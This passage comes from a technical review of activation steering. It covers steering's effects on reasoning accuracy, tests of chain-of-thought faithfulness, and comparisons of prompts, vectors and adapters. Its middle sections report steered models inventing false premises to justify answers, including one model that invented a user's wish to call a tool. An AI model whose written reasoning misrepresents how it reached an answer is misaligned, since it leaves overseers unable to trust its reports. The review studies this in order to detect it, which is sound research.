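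Below that point, accuracy often holds or improves before it falls. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) steered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation (a smaller model trained on R1's outputs) towards shorter reasoning. As steering strength increased, length at first fell substantially with little loss of accuracy, but past a certain strength accuracy dropped sharply while length kept falling. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on maths and common-sense questions rose with steering strength and began to decline at 0.5, the highest value tested.

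The smallest models may tolerate the least steering. *GeoSteer* (Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito, 2026) pushed activations towards those of well-reasoned solutions. Qwen3-1.7B did best at a steering strength of 150, where its accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 82.3% to 84.9%, but the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B fell sharply at strengths above 100.

Steering towards a trait can also change the length of a reply. Herbster and colleagues saw replies grow from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 under strong compassion steering with a fixed coefficient. Length stayed stable under honesty steering, and under compassion steering applied only to misaligned tokens.

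These curves don't show whether errors build up along the chain. Accuracy would fall with strength whether the damage grew from step to step or was the same at every step. Distinguishing the two requires measurements at different positions in the chain, like Vitenko's paragraph counts.

The token limit complicates matters further, because an evaluator usually marks an unfinished answer as wrong. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, steered a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation away from reflecting on its own work. They compared their vector with that of an earlier method, SEAL, on MATH-500:

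| Token limit | No steering | SEAL | Zhuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 18.2% | 42.6% | 50.4% |
| 4,096 | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The gain from steering fell from 32 points to 18 when the token limit rose. SEAL lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points when Vitenko ran it on Qwen3-1.7B with similar problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but much of the apparent improvement in reasoning probably comes from finishing within the limit. Steering towards more reflection at the 1,024-token limit cut accuracy to 3.8%, perhaps partly because fewer answers finished in time.

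### Vectors that improve reasoning

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) kept the model's weights fixed and trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. Using a vector at every layer can match full fine-tuning, and a vector at one layer often recovers a large part of the gain.

Some of that gain comes from how the reply begins. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap to full training, mostly by making the model start its reply with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

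On Llama 3.1 8B with greedy decoding, adding the word "Step" worked better than applying the steering vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed every later token. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered the same model at its first token, which made it reason instead of answering at once. The effect weakened when the steering came later.

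In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered particular reasoning habits, such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty, in DeepSeek-R1 distillations. GPT-4o labeled the sentences in 500 chains of thought by habit, and the steering vector for each habit was the average activation around those sentences minus the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the habit more common and subtracting it made it rarer, in models of 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The team limited responses to 1,000 tokens and didn't report accuracy under steering, so although the vectors change how often a model appears to backtrack, we can't tell whether it backtracks at the right moments.

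Labels of this kind can also be noisy. Zhuang and colleagues found 541 places where a keyword such as "wait" marked a reflection, and had the model continue ten times from just before each one. The reflection came back in fewer than eight of the ten runs at 93.3% of these places. A vector built from only the other 36 raised accuracy at the 1,024-token limit from 42.6% to 49.6%.

Fang and colleagues' logic steering is harder to reconcile with the prediction that the disturbance builds up over a chain of thought, because it acts on every token of the chain and still improves accuracy. On one benchmark, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 70.6% to 75.4%. On average, chains that had been wrong without steering became 9.83 steps shorter, and those that had been right became 2.11 steps longer. In one example, the unsteered model repeatedly output that it couldn't conclude anything, while the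 steered model output the two relevant facts and stopped.

The two averages may exaggerate how selective the steering was. Fang and colleagues sorted the chains by whether the unsteered run got the right answer, and the wrong group probably contained many chains stuck in loops. Almost any change would tend to shorten those. Steering along random directions would be the right comparison for length, but the team reports only its effect on accuracy.

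### Do the gains carry over to harder mathematics?

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built vectors from the difference between GPT-5.1's correct solutions and a model's own solutions to MATH-500 problems. They also chose the layer and strength on MATH-500, then applied the same settings to two harder competitions. "Probe" below is the direction a classifier uses to separate the two kinds of solution, and "LAT" is the main direction along which the paired differences vary.

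| | MATH-500 (held out) | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no steering | 81.4% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 84.3% | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, LAT | 82.9% | 60.0% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 48.6% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probe | 51.8% | 27.5% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAT | 49.6% | 35.0% | 3.3% |

The gains on MATH-500 didn't predict the results on other test sets. But the competition sets are small, with 40 questions in AMC and 30 in AIME. Qwen's gain on AIME under LAT was five correct answers, and Llama's loss was one. Gemma 2 9B solved no AIME problems with or without steering, and its changes were no larger.

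The same benchmark gives clearer evidence that vectors meant to shorten reasoning can reduce accuracy. On Llama, three of the five steering methods shortened reasoning by 19–23%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 50.6% to between 30.6% and 33.8%. Asking for brevity in the prompt shortened reasoning by 29.6%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

### From reasoning vectors to trait vectors

Fang and colleagues found that a model can reason well, even better than before, while being steered at every token of its chain of thought, which rules out the strongest form of the build-up prediction. But reasoning vectors are a biased sample of steering vectors. Sinii and colleagues trained theirs by rewarding correct answers, and the other teams mostly chose a layer and strength that gave good accuracy. Someone building a vector for warmth or honesty selects it for that trait, not for its effect on reasoning.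 Several of the reasoning vectors also work by changing the first word or reducing the number of checks, which isn't enough for a trait that has to show throughout the text.

Random directions are better evidence about steering in general, because nobody selected them to help. Adding random vectors at paragraph breaks left accuracy unchanged in Vitenko's experiments, while adding them at every token often reduced it in Fang and colleagues' experiments. This suggests that steering fewer tokens is safer, although the models, layers and strengths also differed. A trait vector could still do more harm than a random one of the same length, because it points in a direction that the later layers use.

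McKenzie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on unwanted steering at every token, and they found that explicit recovery was rare. But their vectors pulled the model towards an unrelated subject, which conflicts with the question far more than a change of manner would. A model steered to be warmer can still do the arithmetic, and none of these experiments tested whether such a model's later steps in a long calculation were worse than its early ones.

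## Whether the stated reasoning still produces the answer

A steered model can write a fluent, relevant argument that leads to its answer, even though the argument played no part in producing that answer. The steering vector may determine the answer first, and the model then writes a justification for it. In that case, reading the reasoning is a poor way to decide whether to trust the answer, because the model might have given the same answer if the facts had been different.

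Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning. It is sometimes harmless, since a model that can answer an easy question at once may still write out a correct derivation because the prompt asked for one. It becomes a problem when the model has already settled on a wrong answer and writes reasons to support it.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether models already have an answer before they start reasoning. They gave yes-or-no questions to five instruction-tuned models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the residual stream at the colon. For each task, they grouped 500 training questions by the answer the model gave after reasoning. They then computed a direction w, the average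 activation for the "yes" group minus the average for the "no" group.

For 500 new questions, the researchers measured how closely each activation pointed along the direction w. The AUC is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

| Task | AUC, range over five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy, without → with reasoning |
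|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% → 87.8% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% → 88.6% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% → 89.0% |
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |

The answer was hardest to predict on the logic task, where reasoning generally helped most.

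The probe may predict the answer only by detecting features of the question that make one answer likely, even if the model hasn't yet determined its answer. The team therefore tested whether the direction w affects the answer. On questions the model had answered correctly, they added αw at every token after the prompt to push it towards the wrong answer, with strengths of up to 20. For comparison, they used the same strengths in random directions perpendicular to w.

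The comparison with random pushes is essential because a model reduced to guessing would change its answer to a yes-or-no question half the time. An abstract of the same work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reports that steering flipped over 50% of answers, which is weak evidence on its own. Steering along w also flipped more answers than random pushes did for every model and task, which is stronger evidence. The gap was widest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, where random pushes flipped fewer answers than in the smaller models.

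### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, it stated a true premise and answered correctly. When steered with α = 8, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the opposite answer. That answer follows from the false premise, so the response would pass a test of fluency or logic alone.

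In other answers, the reasoning was correct but the conclusion contradicted it. Gemma 2 2B correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

GPT-5-mini judged the flipped answers on two separate questions: whether the reasoning contained a false premise, and whether the conclusion would follow if the premises were true. To check the judge's consistency, Cox and colleagues had it classify 200 of the flipped answers twice:

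| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| False premise, but the conclusion follows | 47 | 41 |
| True premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow | 40 | 35 |
| Both faults | 108 | 122 |
| Neither fault | 5 | 2 |

In the first run, 155 answers had a false premise and 148 had a conclusion that didn't follow. More than half had both faults, though the paper emphasises answers with only one. The share with both rose with steering strength, so the general breakdown that strong steering causes probably explains some of these cases. The judge gave the same label both times in 81.5% of cases. The few answers labelled as having neither fault must be mislabelled, since valid reasoning from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer.

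For the same reason, any argument for a wrong answer must have at least one of these faults, whether or not steering caused the error. The counts therefore don't prove that the model was justifying an answer it had already reached. Showing that would require comparing them with counts from the unsteered model's ordinary mistakes.

In the Messi example, the vector may instead have disturbed what the model recalled about Messi, and the model may then have reasoned normally from the false fact. In that case, the written reasoning did produce the answer. Cox and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain every case, because in some, like the limes, the answer changed while the premises stayed true. But they point out that their vector was still active when the model wrote its answer, so it may have influenced the answer directly.

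An evaluator can separate these routes by swapping the reasoning between the steered and unsteered models. The invented figures below show how often the final answer is wrong for two vectors that look equally harmful in an ordinary test:

| Who writes the reasoning | Who gives the answer | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | Unsteered model | 10% | 10% |
| Unsteered model | Steered model | 15% | 80% |
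| Steered model | Unsteered model | 75% | 15% |
| Steered model | Steered model | 85% | 85% |

Vector A changes the answer mostly by changing the written reasoning, so checking the premises should reveal the errors. Vector B mostly changes the answer directly and leaves the argument sound until its conclusion. The swap can't show whether the model produced a false premise to fit an answer, because an unsteered model would reason from that premise either way.

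### Models trained to reason

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports invented support in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-Z1. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, an external function such as a weather lookup. A probe on their activations predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before any thinking began. Adding a vector built from those early activations changed 11% to 79% of decisions at the highest strengths, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

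In one case, the user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered Qwen model explained that it couldn't play the song. The steered model reasoned that the user wanted music and set the volume to 100.

Two judge models compared the steered and unsteered reasoning. On one benchmark, steering Qwen towards tool calls changed 62 of 100 decisions, and the judges agreed on how to describe 58 of them. In 53, the model had invented a fact, a setting or a user's wish. In the other 5, it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering stopped Qwen from calling a tool, the judges agreed on how to describe 27 changed decisions and found no invented support in any of them. In most, the model hedged at greater length instead. This difference may come from the task, because a model has to make something up to call a tool without the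 necessary information, but not to decline.

Steering Qwen towards tool calls changed more of its decisions when thinking was switched on. With thinking off, the same steering changed only 29% of them. Perhaps thinking gave the steering vector more tokens to act on.

Other results suggest that reasoning models do sometimes decide as they reason. When Cox and colleagues steered GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, they flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did, even for anachronisms, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene. Before the model reasoned, its activations gave little more information about the decision than the input text did. After it reasoned, a probe could read the decision with an AUC of 0.976. With thinking switched off, a probe could already read the decision at the end of the prompt, with an AUC of 0.997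 compared with 0.621 from the text alone.

### Cutting, altering and removing steps

Probes need access to activations, but an evaluator can also test the reasoning by editing it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced most of the standard checks, using a 175-billion-parameter model. Cutting the reasoning short changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on school science questions.

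The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue. One problem required 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The model was clearly using the written steps in that case.

For a steered model that has invented a premise, the most useful alteration is to put the truth back. In the Messi example, the checks would work like this:

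| Check | What the evaluator does | What it means if the answer stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | Asks for the answer before the model has written anything about Messi | The model didn't need the premise to reach its answer |
| Alter | Changes "basketball player" to "footballer" and lets the model continue | The written fact doesn't control the answer |
| Remove | Deletes the sentence about Messi and keeps the rest | That sentence wasn't necessary |

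Each check can give a misleading result. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut, the reasoning was unnecessary, but this doesn't prove that the model chose the answer before reasoning. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning in 50 correct logic answers from Qwen2.5 3B with an ellipsis, and none of the answers changed. Yet the probe had predicted this model's logic answers poorly (AUC 0.690), so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked for it. In a steered model, the vector may also directly influence the answer given after the cut, so the evaluator should repeat the check with steering off.

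A model may also follow its reasoning without needing it. On anachronisms, the ellipsis changed only 2–14% of the five models' answers, but reasoning with a subtle error changed 52–78%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the same distinction between needing a chain of thought and being constrained by it.

Altered reasoning often states a final answer, which the model may copy without using the steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) kept every step of correct maths solutions and changed only the answer in the last sentence. Mistral-7B then gave the wrong answer 98% of the time. An evaluator should therefore remove any statement of the answer before altering the steps, as Cox and colleagues did.

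### Steps that do no work

Removing one step at a time can miss a step that matters, because other steps may contain the same information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step in two settings. They make small random changes to the numbers in the step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original final answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is

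TTS = ½(|N| + |S|),

where N is the change in confidence with the earlier steps intact and S is the change with them altered.

Suppose a step re-checks a sum. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check lowers the model's confidence in its answer from 0.95 to 0.94, so N = 0.01. With the earlier steps altered, confidence is 0.60 with the correct check and 0.10 with the altered one, so S = 0.50. The score is the average of the two, 0.255. Under a removal test, this step would have looked useless, although it can lead the model to the right answer when earlier steps are wrong.

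Many steps fail both tests. On a set of competition-style maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those written by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its reasoning steps was removed. These models were unsteered, so finding steps that don't contribute to the answer in a steered model doesn't show that steering caused them.

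### When a check gives the wrong verdict

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared these checks with human judgements of whether reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. On algebra problems, the results of inserting mistakes agreed moderately well with the human labels for Llama 3.1 8B (kappa 0.54) but barely for Qwen2.5 7B (0.11). The best judge model reached 0.63 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen.

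Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the benchmark's step-removal score was higher for post-hoc reasoning than for faithful reasoning when the answer was correct. The score measures how much the answer's probability changes when a step is missing, so faithful reasoning should score higher. Reasoning that humans considered faithful averaged 0.230, and reasoning they considered post-hoc averaged 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while a justification built around one answer stops supporting that answer when a step is missing.

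The false premise about Messi could pass a removal test even if the model invented it to support an answer that the vector made more likely. If deleting the premise changes the answer, that shows only that the answer depended on it.

A prompted judge did better than the other methods in this study, with an AUC of 0.782, but it was weaker on wrong answers (0.679) than on correct ones (0.830). This is a problem for steering tests, where the wrong answers matter most. The human labels are also uncertain, because people can't see how a model reached its answer.

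Evidence from models with altered knowledge is closer to steering. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edited what models knew and tested whether faithfulness metrics could identify the explanations that matched the edits. It found shortcomings in existing metrics and recommends avoiding edits that produce unnatural text. *CASE* (2026) reports that cutting the reasoning short and replacing it with filler were among the most reliable checks in that study.

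### Steering the link between reasoning and answer

An intervention can also change how much the model uses its reasoning, even when the text stays the same. Zhao and colleagues built a vector from the difference in activations between steps with high and low scores, then added it to the tokens of a corrupted step that the model had been ignoring. On competition problems, this made a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation follow the error and give a wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random vector.

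The reverse experiment is more worrying for ordinary steering. The team tried to make the model disregard a corrupted step that had misled it. Subtracting their vector restored the correct answer in 35% to 91% of cases across three models and three sets of problems, but random vectors also did so in 21% to 77%. These figures come from the best layer for each method, so they overstate the typical effect. Steering in an arbitrary direction can apparently make a model stop following a written step. This helped here because the step was wrong, but the same steering might make a model ignore a correct one.

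A small informal experiment suggests that where a vector comes from also matters. A researcher used LoRA to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation to write irrelevant reasoning and then answer school maths problems correctly. The model kept nearly all its accuracy, so it hardly needed relevant reasoning for these problems. The researcher then averaged the difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models at two positions, the start of the reasoning and just after the closing thinking tag.

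Subtracting the first vector from the fine-tuned model made its reasoning relevant again. Subtracting the second made the final answer less helpful and more like the irrelevant reasoning, while adding it made the answer address the question more, though not coherently. The researcher guesses that the second vector controls how closely the answer imitates the reasoning. The steered text was often ungrammatical or repetitive, and the vectors had little effect on the original model, so these results are tentative. They do suggest testing the reasoning and the answer separately, because a vector that repairs one may damage the other.

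Steering can make a model's stated reasoning more accurate without changing what determines the answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested models with cues that suggested wrong answers. Steering made Gemma 3 12B mention more often that it had used a cue, but it used cues about as often as before. Steering didn't reliably increase these mentions in the two smaller models.

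### Comparing with the original model

Unaltered models also write reasoning after they have settled on an answer, so a test needs their results as a baseline. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 671B and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. On MMLU exam questions, probes could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before another model could infer it from the text. On harder graduate science questions, the probes and the other model improved at more similar rates. Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the exam questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. MMLU mostly tests recall, so a steered model that settles on an answer early in those questions may be behaving normally.

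Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the expected answer. So in these unaltered models, visible doubt usually meant real uncertainty somewhere in the response. This may not hold under steering, since Esakkiraja and colleagues found that steering a model against its decision often produced long hedging even when the decision stayed the same.

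Useful questions for testing an altered model are ones that need several steps and depend on facts the evaluator can look up. The evaluator would run both models on the same questions and record these results separately:

- **Premises:** the share of factual claims that are false, checked against a reference and not only against a judge's memory.
- **Inferences:** the share of conclusions that don't follow, with the judge told to assume that the premises are true.
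- **Dependence:** how often the answer changes when the evaluator cuts the reasoning short or corrects a false premise.
- **Fluency:** scored by a separate judge, so that good prose can't hide a false premise.

The evaluator should also check correct answers, because a model can support a correct answer with an invented fact. Suppose 9% of the original model's answers contain a false premise, compared with 21% of the steered model's, while both models draw invalid conclusions in 5%. Steering has then raised the rate of false premises by 12 percentage points and left the inferences about as sound as before, but a single coherence score might show no difference between the models.

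Tests of how much a steered model's answers depend on its written reasoning should also be run on the original model. If cutting the reasoning in half leaves 80% of the original model's answers unchanged and 85% of the steered model's, steering accounts for at most the 5-point difference. Both models should get the same questions and cut points, because harder questions and earlier cuts change more answers even in an unaltered model. The same comparison works for adapters. Lobo and colleagues used similar checks and found that answers depended less on the written steps after fine-tuning.

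## Comparing prompts, vectors and adapters at equal effect or equal cost

Comparing a steered model with the original shows what the steering did, but not whether a prompt or an adapter would have done better. A comparison between methods also depends on how strongly each one acts. Take a vector and an adapter meant to produce the same behaviour, with these invented scores out of 100:

| | Behaviour | Coherence |
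|---|---|---|
| Vector, α = 1 | 40 | 93 |
| Vector, α = 2 | 70 | 80 |
| Vector, α = 3 | 80 | 55 |
| Adapter | 70 | 86 |

The vector appears to preserve coherence better than the adapter at α = 1, but to damage it severely at α = 3. These comparisons are misleading because the two methods have the same effect on behaviour only at α = 2, where the adapter reduces coherence less. This result holds only for that amount of behaviour change. A developer who wants a weaker effect would have to scale the adapter down and compare again, and the vector might then preserve coherence better.

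Many published comparisons, including the test of Auto Steer against prompting, use one default strength per method. An evaluator can compare methods more fairly by letting each use the strength that gives it the best combined score for behaviour and quality, by matching the methods on coherence, or by limiting the loss of capability and measuring how far each method changes behaviour within that limit.

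### One combined score

The best-known case for prompting comes from a benchmark with a single combined score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters follow ordinary instructions while also working in one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

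3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. Gibberish about the bridge therefore scores no better than a fine answer that never mentions it.

AxBench applies the formula to each answer before averaging, which rewards consistency. If a method scores 1 for the concept and 2 for everything else on every answer, its overall score is 1.5. If its concept score is instead 2 on half the answers and 0 on the other half, with the other scores still at 2, its average concept score is the same but its overall score falls to 1.0.

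Each steering method could use the best of 14 strengths for each concept. To keep this from favouring steering, Wu and colleagues chose the strength on five instructions and reported the score on five others. Prompts had no strength to tune, but another language model wrote a prompt for each concept. These are the scores with steering at layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
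| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. The paper counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, but LoReFT edits activations, so fine-tuning's second place is not evidence for changing the weights. On the 2B model, the top three methods scored nearly the same, and full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts. Prompting led clearly on the 9B model, probably because that model follows instructions better.

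The task also suits prompts, since "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction to write. Prompts may do worse at removing a behaviour, as they did when Macocco and colleagues tried to reduce toxic language.

Choosing the best strength can also make later comparisons unfair. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, chose its steering settings to maximise the combined score but reported an average for prompts. This comparison is fair only if the chosen settings are then tested on new instructions.

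### What later methods achieved

Newer methods have outscored the prompts on AxBench, though only narrowly on the 9B model. Heyman and Vandeputte list several in *Steer Like the LLM*. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to produce the steering from a written instruction, scored 0.742 on the 2B model and 1.091 on the 9B. RePS, a new training objective, raised LoRA's score to 0.793 on the 2B model but only to 0.631 on the 9B. Their own method scored highest on both models, with 0.871 on the 2B and 1.120 on the 9B.

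Their method learns to imitate a prompt. At every layer it changes the activation h of each token to

h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z,

where z is the steering vector, and w and b determine how strongly to push that token. Training adjusts all three so that the activations match those the model has when the prompt contains the instruction. Apart from the cutoff at zero, the push has the same form as the one a rank-1 adapter adds, so it is partly a matter of convention that we call this steering.

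The separate scores show where the gain comes from. The prompt's combined scores here differ slightly from those above, apparently because they come from a new run.

| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt | 0.72 | 1.76 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 2B, imitation of a prompt | 1.06 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| 9B, prompt | 1.06 | 1.86 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 9B, imitation of a prompt | 1.20 | 1.74 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

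The imitation mentions the concept more and follows the instruction less. On the 2B model, it scores a third of a point lower on following instructions, so the prompt is still the better choice for a developer who mainly wants the question answered. A combined score depends on how the two measures are weighted, and not every developer would choose the same weights.

The judge is about as reliable as one human rater, which isn't very reliable. Yang and colleagues report that when five people rated AxBench answers, their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's. Some concepts are also impossible to judge fairly. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* excluded punctuation marks and function words from its human study, because text steered towards them looks the same as broken text.

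### What each method costs to run

Steering papers often claim that vectors add little overhead at inference, and the same is true of prompts. Wu, AxBench's first author, calculated the memory use of each method in *On representation steering* (2025). A 100-token prompt takes up about 2.5% of the attention cache in a 4,096-token context, and that share shrinks as the context grows. A steering vector takes about 0.02% and a rank-8 adapter about 0.4%. Replacing the prompt with either one therefore saves little memory overall, and both need extra files and engineering. For these reasons, Wu recommends always starting with a prompt as a baseline.

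Steering with a trained network takes more compute up front than prompting, which requires no training. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) trains a network of 97.6 million parameters to steer the 2B model, using AxBench's set of 16,000 concepts, and also tests it on concepts left out of training.

The best argument against prompts is that a user can write text that overrides them. Wu reports that interventions trained with RePS to suppress a concept resisted attacks of this kind that defeated prompting.

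### Equal coherence

Comparing methods at the same coherence avoids having to weigh behaviour against quality. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for three traits: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. For each steering method, they searched for the strength that gave a target coherence:

1. Start with a range for α of 0 to 10.
2. Generate answers at the midpoint and have a judge score their coherence.
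3. If the average is above the target, keep the upper half of the range. Otherwise keep the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is narrower than 0.01 or a fixed number of steps is complete.
5. Find the two tested results with coherence just above and just below the target, and interpolate the trait score between them.

Suppose the target coherence is 80. One strength gives a coherence of 88 and a trait score of 60, and a slightly higher strength gives a coherence of 76 and a trait score of 84. The target is two-thirds of the way from 88 to 76, so the estimated trait score is 60 + ⅔ × 24 = 76.

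The search is reliable only if coherence falls steadily as the strength α rises. If coherence falls, recovers and falls again, the search may select the wrong strength.

They used two targets, a coherence of 80 and whatever coherence the prompted model had. Each cell gives the trait score at 80 and then at the prompt's coherence:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
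| Difference of averages, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 79.3 / 57.4 | 89.0 / 50.1 | 71.6 / 48.8 |
| Imitation of a prompt, one layer | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 98.9 / 95.8 | 98.9 / 91.3 | 96.1 / 83.6 |
| Imitation of a prompt, every layer | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
| Prompt | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

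The ranking of methods can depend on the coherence level at which they are compared, so testing at one level is not enough. On Qwen, the difference of averages beats the trained vector at a coherence of 80 but falls well behind it at the prompt's coherence, which was evidently higher. *Steering at the Source* compares attention heads with the residual stream by averaging over a range of coherence levels, which is safer.

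At the same coherence, the single-layer imitation lost to prompting on all three models in the paper, and only the methods that steer every layer beat prompting, narrowly on the Llama models and clearly on Qwen. The single-layer imitation did beat prompting on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen at a coherence of 80, but that comparison isn't equal, because the prompted answers were more coherent.

The judge had the same instructions as the one in *Steering at the Source*, so it ignored correctness. Outputs with equal coherence scores here may therefore differ in how good their reasoning is.

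The results for formatting instructions were less clear. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions such as avoiding commas or writing a set number of sections, this time with α fixed at 1. Prompting did better than every steering method on two of the four models and worse than the best one on the other two. A single vector for "use several sections" can't specify how many, which put steering at a disadvantage on five of the twelve kinds of instruction.

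Combining a prompt with the single-layer version of the method worked better than either alone. The combination raised accuracy over prompting by 7 to 24 percentage points and lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points.

### A capability budget

Raj first sets a capability budget, which is the most benchmark accuracy the model may lose to steering, and then looks for the steering strength that changes behaviour most within that limit. The best results at a series of budgets form a behaviour–capability frontier.

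The protected benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a short passage). For each strength α and benchmark k, let ΔAₖ be the change in accuracy, and let L(ΔAₖ) be its lower 95% confidence bound. A strength is within a budget of ε if

the smallest L(ΔAₖ) ≥ −ε.

Using the lower bound means that steering has to be shown to do little harm. A small average loss isn't enough if the uncertainty is large. Here is an invented example, with all figures in percentage points:

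| α | Gain in behaviour | MMLU bound | ARC bound | HellaSwag bound | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 11 | −1.9 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| 1.5 | 16 | −3.1 | −2.7 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| 2 | 14 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −7.2 | −7.2 |

If the allowed loss is 1 point, the rule selects α = 0.5, for a gain of 5 points. It selects α = 1 for an allowed loss of 3 points, with a gain of 11, and α = 1.5 for an allowed loss of 5 points, with a gain of 16. It would never select α = 2, which has a larger loss and a smaller gain than α = 1.5. If no steering strength met the limit, the rule would select α = 0.

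After choosing a strength, Raj freezes it and retests it on new questions. A setting survives if its gain in behaviour is still reliably above zero and all three benchmark bounds still meet the budget. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, seven behaviours and two directions of steering gave 56 cases:

| Budget | Cases that used steering | Survived | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 |
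|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
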